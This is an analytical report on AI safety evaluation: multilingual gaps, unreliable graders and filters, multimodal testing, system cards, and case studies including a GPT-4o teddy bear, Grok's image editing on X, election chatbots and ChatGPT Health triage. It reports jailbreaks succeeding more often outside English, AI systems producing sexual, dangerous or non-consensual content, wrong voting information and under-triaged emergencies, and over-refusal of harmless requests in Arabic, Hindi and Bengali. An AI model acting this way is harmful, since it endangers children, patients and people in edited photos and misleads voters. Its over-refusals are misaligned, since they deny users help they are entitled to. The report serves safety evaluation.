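The models tested in 2023, which are now obsolete, were much less safe outside English. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) recounts that GPT-4's safeguards failed on 79% of a set of harmful requests in low-resource languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models in ten languages, and all four gave more unsafe answers outside English.

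The largest government test found a smaller gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which was run by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the EU. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's rules). They translated all or some of these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers. Human reviewers at the institutes checked its grades, and their judgement counted where the two disagreed.

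On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable and 74% of the other's. English was generally a little better, and the other languages came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, however, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other, so a developer can't assume that English results are always the most favourable.

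The institutes ran most of the tests only once, and the models are old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025, and the latest joint test of any kind that it found is from July 2025.

A smaller and more recent test included languages with less data. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, responded to the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%). By the rule of three, zero unsafe answers to 75 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4%, so the overall gap is probably real. The gap is less certain for any single language. Tagalog had five unsafe answers, and a difference of five to zero would occur about 6% of the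 time if the two languages were equally safe. Software did both the translation and the grading, which adds doubt.

*IndicSafe* (2026) measures consistency across 12 South Asian languages. The same prompt received the same safety verdict across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this figure requires all 12 languages to agree, it could arise even if each language independently matched the usual verdict about 84% of the time ($0.84^{12} \approx 0.12$). But a model that behaves differently for one prompt in six is still inconsistent, and some of the errors were refusals of harmless requests in low-resource scripts.

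The best evidence of progress comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Opus 4.6 in seven languages in early 2026:

| Language | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |

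English had the highest rate of harmful answers, the reverse of the pattern in 2023. Arabic speakers got the fewest harmful answers but had nearly three times as many harmless requests refused as English speakers. LinguaSafe, an independent benchmark that Mustafa and Wu review, found a similar trade-off in a Claude model for Arabic and Thai. A company that measured only harmful answers would miss this trade-off, as would many researchers, since only five of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review measured wrongful refusals systematically.

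These requests were also easy for recent models, so Anthropic wrote a harder set of 140,000 prompts, but ran it only in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused 0.04% of harmless English requests in the ordinary test and 8.5% in the harder one. Its 0.13% refusal rate in Hindi on the ordinary test is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle difficult requests in Hindi.

For obvious requests in the seven languages that Anthropic tests, the gap has nearly closed. Those seven don't include languages like Yoruba or Telugu, for which much less evidence exists. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

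### Why translating an English test is not enough

Translation is the cheapest way to extend a test to a new language, and it is very common. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, including 10 tests of general ability, and only 8 of the 37 consist entirely of material written by native speakers.

Translated test items may be wrong. LinguaSafe reports errors in 71% of its machine-translated Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. After a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. Another benchmark reports that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and made other passages milder. Such errors can make a model look safer than it is. If a harmful request becomes nonsense in Bengali, the model will probably give a harmless reply, which the developer will record as a success.

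Even a perfectly translated test can check for the wrong harms. In the joint exercise, a Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so there was no harm to prevent. Missing a real harm is more dangerous, and a translated test includes only the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, has seven categories that don't appear in the standard Western lists, including supernatural beliefs and regional separatism.

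A government's local categories of unsafe content may include opinions about separatism that its citizens have every right to express. The developer has to decide which local rules to accept, and should state that choice alongside the results.

ChatGPT failed on 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark based partly on Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese benchmarks. Local knowledge seems to matter, but FLAMES also uses more deliberately difficult prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference is cultural.

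*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates these effects better by pairing literal translations with culturally adapted versions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers searched several models for the internal activity pattern that accompanies refusals in English. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of this signal remained. The models represented the literal and adapted versions almost identically (a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), which suggests that they captured the meaning of the requests but didn't connect it with refusing. This evidence is indirect, since a model might refuse in Hausa through some other internal pattern, but it gives reason to doubt that adapting the prompts alone would reveal or fix every problem.

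Translated tests also tend to use formal, standard language. Many people in Singapore mix English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil within a sentence, and millions of Indians mix Hindi and English. Mustafa and Wu judged that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks did not account for dialect or mixed speech. This scoring was fairly subjective, and a second scorer often disagreed, so the exact number is doubtful. The omission matters because IndoSafety found considerably more unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau than in formal Indonesian.

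The alternative to translation is to pay people who speak the language to write or adapt the prompts. One project paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour. If someone could adapt ten prompts an hour, the joint exercise's 700 prompts would cost less than $4,000 per language even at the top rate, which any large developer could afford. Finding the right people may be harder. A benchmark of Arabic prompts recruited 110 native speakers from eight countries, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt.

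### Graders and filters that don't know the language

Good prompts don't help much if nobody can reliably judge the answers. Developers often use another language model to judge them, and that model may be weak in the same languages as the one it grades.

Vij and colleagues measured how often their automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
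| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the gap in safety between English and the other languages, so a developer who used only this grader couldn't have measured that gap with confidence. More data in a language didn't guarantee better grading, since the grader did better in Kiswahili than in French.

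Disagreements most often arose when a model began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained how to preserve the sample.

Such grading errors can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both English and Telugu, and the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 50% in Telugu. If the grader never flags a harmless answer, the developer will see rates of 9% and 5% and conclude that the model is safer in Telugu. To correct for this, the developer needs human grades for a sample of answers in each language.

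Some answers don't fit a choice between safe and unsafe. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, one model switched between Telugu and English and invented a film career for him. The answer revealed no private information, but the model would be a poor choice for explaining a prescription in Telugu. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly criticizes existing benchmarks, which mostly record whether a model refuses. They can count bad grammar as a safety result, and they miss answers in which the model agrees with a user's dangerous belief.

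The reviewers also found that the models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where these would seem impolite. A grader that looks for "I can't help with that" could therefore count a polite refusal as compliance. They found the explanations that came with refusals less useful in Farsi than in English.

Filters have the same weakness, with more immediate consequences because they act on real conversations. They are usually measured by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which a filter called WildGuard scored 79% on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2% on Tamil. If WildGuard raised no false alarms in Tamil, that score would mean it caught about 1% of harmful messages. Amazon's commercial filter scored 67% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. WildGuard's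 makers had evaluated it only in English, so its failure in Tamil is mainly a problem for a company that installs it on a Singaporean service without checking how it performs in Tamil.

Other filters block too many harmless requests. One type blocks statistically unusual text, on the theory that attacks tend to look strange. In one study, such filters blocked 87% of harmless questions in Bengali and 98% of harmless questions that mixed languages. A safety case that relied on such a filter would be accurate about harmful requests, but the product would be useless to most people who write in Bengali.

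### Photographs, voices and long documents

A model's permitted inputs can expand unnoticed, just as its languages can. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes a family of models that accept text, images and, in some smaller versions, audio. The input can be up to 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 190,000 English words. Safety tests outside English have not expanded to match. Of the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, 34 cover only text. One of the other three covers toxic speech in 30 languages, and another covers images combined with text in 10.

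Text-only tests miss dangers that arise only when text is combined with an image. The question "Can I take two of these?" is harmless and unanswerable on its own. With a photograph of a pill bottle, it becomes a medical question whose answer depends on the label. If glare hides the decimal point in "0.5 mg", the model may read a dose ten times too high and then reason correctly from the wrong number. A filter that checks only the typed message will not check the label.

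Images can also make models refuse harmless requests. During the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed too many such refusals on sensitive topics and traced them to prompts containing images. Further training reduced the problem, but Anthropic could address it only because its tests included images.

Speech reaches a model in one of two ways. Some products turn the recording into text first and give the model the transcript. The text evidence then applies to the transcript, which may differ from what the person said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software mishears 2% of words in one accent and 8% in another. In a question about a child's medicine, three words may be critical: the drug, the amount and the unit. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is

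$$1-0.98^3 \approx 6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-0.92^3 \approx 22\%$$

The model would get the same score for both speakers on a typed test, because typed questions already contain the correct words. To find the difference, the developer would have to ask people with different accents to read the questions aloud, then grade the final answers. The product could also repeat the drug and dose and ask the user to confirm them, which would catch many of these errors whatever their cause.

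Other products give the model the audio directly. This avoids transcription errors and lets the model detect crying or slurred speech, which matters when a user is in crisis. But the developer then has to show, by testing with audio, that safety training on text also works for speech, because a model that refuses a typed request may not refuse the same request when it is spoken.

Long documents need separate tests for a similar reason. The invented assistant described earlier had a limit of 5,000 words, and Gemma 4's limit is nearly 40 times that. Suppose a user uploads a patient's medical record, which mentions an allergy only on page 180, and asks whether a new drug is safe. A test with short questions can't show whether the model will find the allergy. The developer could put the same fact in different places in records of different lengths and measure how often the model uses it. A scanned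 record in Spanish would need its own test, like the photo of a Spanish prescription.

### What recent system cards report

Developers publish some of this evidence in system cards or model cards, but in formats that are hard to compare:

| Model | Safety by language | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate rates for seven languages | A note on wrongful refusals during training |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One figure for several languages together, as a change from the previous model | A separate safety figure, also as a change |
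| Claude Fable 5.1 | One rate for the same seven languages together | Tests of ability in a section on multimodal tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | No breakdown in the section on model safety | Safety tests of requests that combine text and images |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists text, multilingual and image safety separately, which is useful because the three can change independently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the model's text and image figures moved by 3.1 and 2.3 percentage points from the previous version, while the multilingual figure moved by only 0.1 points in the opposite direction. But these changes alone don't show whether the model fails once in 10 requests or once in 10,000. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists separate cards for its audio models, so a company that builds a voice product should start with those.

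OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally handled disallowed requests with images more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These tests are closer to the pill-bottle case than any text test is, but they measure how the model responds to disallowed requests, not whether it misreads a label.

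Anthropic has become less specific about languages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 acknowledges that output quality varies by language, but combines the results for harmful requests across languages into a single rate for each test. Without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model), 94.7% of responses were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's website, which includes safety instructions, the rate was 99.5%. Both tests left out the filters that Anthropic adds in normal use, and Anthropic grades these answers strictly.

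The combined rate could hide a large difference between languages. If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts, a model that failed 37% of the time in one language and never in the others would have an overall failure rate of 5.3%. This is very unlikely, given how similar Opus 4.6's failure rates were across languages. But those differences were small partly because its overall failure rate was below 1%, and a rate of 5% leaves more room for variation.

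A company that wants to build a Hindi product on Fable 5.1 can't get a failure rate for Hindi from this figure, and California's disclosure law doesn't require Anthropic to publish one. Anthropic has already tested the model in Hindi, so it could publish the rate at almost no cost. For a Yoruba product, the company would have to pay for its own test, because good results in English don't show how often the model fails in Yoruba.

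## New products and integrations built on the same model

A company that builds a Yoruba product on an existing model usually changes much more than the language. The model's provider controls almost everything around the model in its own app. Other companies use a developer interface, which lets their software send text or images to the model and receive its answers. These companies decide what instructions the model gets, what it can look up, who uses it and where its answers appear.

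In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about ten times as often without a system prompt as with the one from Anthropic's website. A developer who leaves the prompt empty therefore loses much of the app's protection.

| What changes | What the provider may assume | How a new product can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model has the app's safety instructions | The developer writes different ones, or none |
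| Filters | Software screens requests and answers | The developer leaves optional filters off |
| Data | The model can look up current facts | Web search is off |
| Tools | A bad answer stays in a private chat | The product publishes it immediately |
| Audience | Users are at least 13 | The product is a teddy bear |
| Default trust | Users know that the model makes mistakes | The product introduces itself as the user's best friend |
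| Complaints | The provider hears about bad answers | Customers complain to the company that sold them the product |

The last row makes the others harder to notice, because a developer that passes on a serious complaint may be reporting its own breach of the provider's rules and could lose access to the model.

When one of these assumptions fails, it helps to know whether anyone had stated or enforced it, and whether it could ever have been true of the product. A provider can add an unstated assumption to its assumptions of use, but this won't help if the product was designed for people the provider had excluded.

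### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In 2025 the US consumer group PIRG bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests of the other three: a robot called Miko 3, a stuffed rocket from Curio, and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy.

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It told the testers where knives, pills and matches are usually kept in a home. When they asked about sex or drugs early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the testers hadn't mentioned. OpenAI already knew that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

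Murray and colleagues think a child would be unlikely to ask these questions in the same way. They present the answers as a sample and give no failure rates, so the test shows that the bear could fail like this but not how often it would.

The other toys did better, although Curio's privacy policy also lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. Curio's rocket refused to discuss weapons even in a long game about Norse warriors. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it less engaging but also hard to lead gradually towards an unsuitable topic. The toymakers' designs therefore seem to have provided much of the children's protection.

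A toy can also introduce faults that a test of the language model would miss. Miko 3's speech recognition sometimes transcribed the robot's name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. The robot then talked about the game, even with the user's age set to five.

Owners of the toy bear Kumma could switch it to other models on a web page. Testers got its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when it ran on one of these, Mistral Large. Evidence about the bear running on GPT-4o doesn't cover the Mistral version, and cutting off the toymaker's access to OpenAI's models wouldn't by itself affect that version.

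OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, but it allowed toy companies to build on them under a policy that requires developers to keep minors safe. It offered these companies some tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG couldn't establish whether they had to use them. The stated age limit therefore never held for a talking teddy bear. FoloToy could have met the duty to keep minors safe, but there is little sign that OpenAI enforced it on the company before PIRG published its results.

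OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma, but by the following month the bear was back on sale and no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. PIRG still found that safeguards varied between toys.

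FoloToy was in the best position to know, since it was selling a toy and could have found the problem by talking to the toy for an hour. OpenAI had less information, partly because in 2022 it had stopped requiring most developers to register their applications. But it could have asked each new developer whether children would use the product, and tested the products of those who said yes.

### One-click image editing on X

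Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can generate and alter images. On 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users of his social network X could edit any image on the platform with one click. Red Hot Cyber notes that users could edit other people's photos without their consent. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to produce nudes but complied when users asked it to show people in revealing clothes.

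People could already use software to alter a photograph in this way. X added an enormous supply of photos of real people, an easy way to edit each one and a public place to post the result. Suppose 1% of people tempted to undress someone in a photo would save it and upload it to a separate app, while half would press a button beside it. Adding the button would increase attempts fiftyfold. A standard safety test would not detect the increase, because the model would still refuse the same share of requests.

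The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced on X over 11 days, using a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it generated there. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 images sexualised children, or one every 41 seconds according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

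Because the sample was so large, chance would move the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualised image affects the total much more. CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and used an AI tool to classify the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its total isn't a count of victims, because it mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could move it by about a fifth. But even if only one in ten of the sexualised images was an altered photo of someone who hadn't agreed, there would have been 300,000 of them in less than two weeks.

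On 9 January, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature, but a subscription is no evidence that the person in the photo has agreed to the edit. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. By then, several governments had demanded internal data or threatened to suspend the service, and Indonesia and Malaysia had become the first countries to block Grok.

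This feature could be safe only if the people in the edited pictures didn't mind. That assumption was false from the start, whatever X's rules required, because the button worked on strangers' photos. Poor communication between a provider and an integrator is also hard to blame, since Musk controlled both companies. Early on, he reposted generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis.

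X knew which account had posted each photo, so it could easily have let people edit only photos they had posted, much as Tesla could have used its road data to restrict Autopilot. This would have been an imperfect test of consent, since people post pictures of friends and former partners, but it would have removed the easiest way to target a stranger.

The EU has since written consent into law. European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which the AI Act prohibits AI-generated intimate content made without consent, along with child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text:

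- It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of such a person in "sexually explicit activities".
- The person's consent has to be explicit and specific to that generation or manipulation.
- It applies to selling, putting into service or using such a system.
- The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

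Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not place a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, which can include safe prompt design and abuse detection. Because the ban applies to AI systems, a model could be legal in one product and illegal in another that removes its filters.

However, the ban may miss much of what happened on X. CCDH's total included pictures of people in swimwear, and an ordinary reading of "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" would exclude many of them. The Commission's guidelines may clarify this. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027.

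### Chatbots that gave voters the wrong information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products common voter questions, using wording from popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

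The results varied between products. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reports Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. This is plausible, because Anthropic had tied several of its election measures to its own app. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, and a banner there that directs people with voting questions to a nonpartisan source. It also explains that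 Claude can find recent information when web search is enabled, but a developer's product might lack web search as well as the instructions and the banner.

In an earlier study of chatbots and German state elections, AlgorithmWatch warned that developer interfaces can have different settings and hidden instructions from those of the public chatbots, so tests run through them may show little about what ordinary users see.

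However, NPR also reports that the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain most of the errors. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of questions about the midterms. Suppose that it did the same for the nonprofit's questions, and that every answer without a search was wrong. This would account for an error rate of only 8%. For a third of all answers to be wrong, the error rate among answers that did use a search would have to be

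$$\frac{0.333-0.08}{0.92} \approx 27\%$$

Searching is therefore not enough. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a similar finding from *The Washington Post*, which asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 voter guides. Errors were frequent and often came from inaccurate websites that the chatbots cited. Some of those sites appeared to have been written with help from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply reliable election information, but these didn't prevent significant errors.

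In April, Anthropic published reassuring results from two tests, but neither measured whether Claude would give a voter the right registration deadline. One tested whether Opus 4.7 refused harmful election requests and helped with legitimate ones, and the model responded appropriately to all 600 prompts. The other recorded whether Claude searched for current information. Anthropic could have checked Claude's answers about deadlines against official sources before the election.

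The April post at least partly states the assumption that Claude would have its app's safeguards, since it names Claude.ai. But it doesn't present those safeguards as a condition developers must meet, or suggest that Anthropic enforced them on other companies' products. The further assumption that the safeguards were enough to keep answers accurate was probably false even in the app.

A direct comparison would show how much the interface matters. If Claude's true error rate were 33% on the developer interface and 20% on the web app, about 180 independent questions on each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Graders shouldn't know which interface an answer came from. Even if the web app did much better, the developer interface's error rate would still be the relevant one for a company that builds a voting guide on that interface without adding its own safeguards.

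## Medical, legal and financial use of general-purpose assistants

General-purpose assistants came to give medical, legal and financial advice without their developers first deciding to offer it, although a person often needs a licence to do the same work. People ask about a rash or an eviction notice because the assistant is already on their phone. The answers improve, so more people ask. The developer then adds and advertises features for these users, while its terms still say that the product isn't meant for diagnosis or professional advice.

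Health is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* estimated in January 2026 that over 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. By July the number had passed 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The January product let users connect medical records and wellness apps, but only a small group had access. OpenAI opened it to US users on 23 July (OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026) and brought it to Mac and Android in November (Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*, 2026). That month, OpenAI also added agents that can operate other healthcare software to its separate product for healthcare organisations (OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

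Data on legal and financial use are much weaker than data on medical use. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT had a category for health but none for legal or financial questions. In a 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group, 56% of British adults said they had used AI in the past year to help manage their money, but this could include anything from household budgeting to pension planning.

As use grew, warnings became rare in the answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found a medical disclaimer in 26.3% of language models' answers in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret images such as chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. A user may therefore see the company's warning only once, on a launch page or in the terms.

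### When software becomes a medical device

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then regulate it, and may require evidence of safety before it goes on sale. Whether the FDA can regulate a product as a medical device therefore depends largely on how it determines what the maker intends.

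eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the text of the federal rule, refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from:

- what the company says in labels, advertising and other statements
- the design of the product
- the circumstances in which people get and use it, including uses that the company knows about but doesn't advertise.

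Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists internal company documents and a product's "well-known uses and abuses" among the possible evidence of intended use. A disclaimer is therefore relevant but doesn't settle what the intended use is.

Under an exception in the rule, a maker's knowledge that doctors use its FDA-authorised device for a purpose the FDA hasn't authorised doesn't by itself prove that the maker intends that use. A general assistant doesn't fit this exception, because the FDA hasn't authorised it and most of the people asking aren't doctors. This doesn't automatically make the assistant a device, since the company's knowledge is still only one piece of evidence.

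The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by student fellow Quincy Martin and Harvard law student Alex Peile, argues that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device. OpenAI states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but can expect people to use it that way to avoid the cost of a doctor. Martin and Peile treat the lack of guardrails against such use as a design choice, and therefore as evidence that OpenAI intends it.

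This argument seems too broad, because a search engine also lets people look up their symptoms. OpenAI's own description of the product is more specific evidence. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, quote OpenAI's aim that the product should judge "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is very close to triage, or deciding how soon someone needs care. They add that OpenAI's health benchmark includes emergency triage. A company that designs and tests a product for a task is in a weak position to deny that it intends that use.

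The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The definition doesn't include known use, so a disclaimer probably counts for more in the EU, as long as the marketing doesn't contradict it. General-purpose software also doesn't become a device under the regulation merely because people use it in healthcare. OpenAI didn't initially offer ChatGPT Health in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

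### What the FDA changed in 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support software for clinicians and general wellness products, both of which can fall outside medical device rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

Decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

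1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the reasons, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Under the 2022 version, the software also had to offer several options, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Critics objected that developers had to invent alternatives even where guidelines pointed to one treatment. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

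This helps companies that sell to doctors, but software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers still meets the definition of a device. FDA gives the example of a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. Software that suggests the same diagnosis to a doctor and a patient could therefore meet the definition only when the patient uses it, and a general assistant usually can't tell which of them is asking. A phone picture of a mole also counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a doctor who uploads one to a general assistant has already gone beyond the first condition.

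Meeting the definition doesn't mean that the FDA will act, because under its existing policies it leaves some low-risk device software alone.

The wellness guidance covers products for a healthy lifestyle. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the 2026 version includes wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if they meet conditions such as not prompting "specific clinical action". A chatbot can suggest a bedtime routine, which would count as wellness on this basis, and in the same conversation advise doubling a blood-pressure pill, which would not.

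The FDA's commissioner presented both documents as a way to promote AI innovation, but the decision-support guidance mentions AI only in passing and the wellness guidance doesn't specifically address AI products. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. If a product is a device, its manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, because evaluating the underlying model wouldn't be enough. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

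The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. Until the FDA decides, the legal status of consumer health chatbots remains uncertain.

A company can avoid this uncertainty by stating a narrow medical purpose and submitting evidence for it. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc's software for managing type 2 diabetes, which the company describes as the first cleared software with patient-facing language models (IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*). General-purpose models behave much like such products without clearance. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025)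 found that two popular models readily gave device-like decision support in a range of scenarios, although the FDA had authorised no language model for that purpose.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health could tell how urgently people needed care. Doctors wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with findings such as laboratory results. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something like insurance or transport made care hard to get. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options:

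- **A:** stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- **B:** make an appointment for some time in the next few weeks
- **C:** get medical attention in the next day or two
- **D:** go straight to an emergency department.

Three doctors had independently decided which option was right. ChatGPT Health chose an option that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 emergency responses, or 52%, and this figure made the headlines. But those 64 responses came from only two medical conditions. A supplementary test covered four more:

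| Emergency | Responses | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Across all six conditions, the rate is 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many real emergencies the product misses, because that depends on how common each condition is among its users. The asthma result is still worrying. In one version, the model identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then argued that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure.

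ChatGPT Health also often recommended too much care. It did so in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, though it sent none of these patients to an emergency department. The share was 95% when the case included no laboratory results or similar findings, which most people at home don't have.

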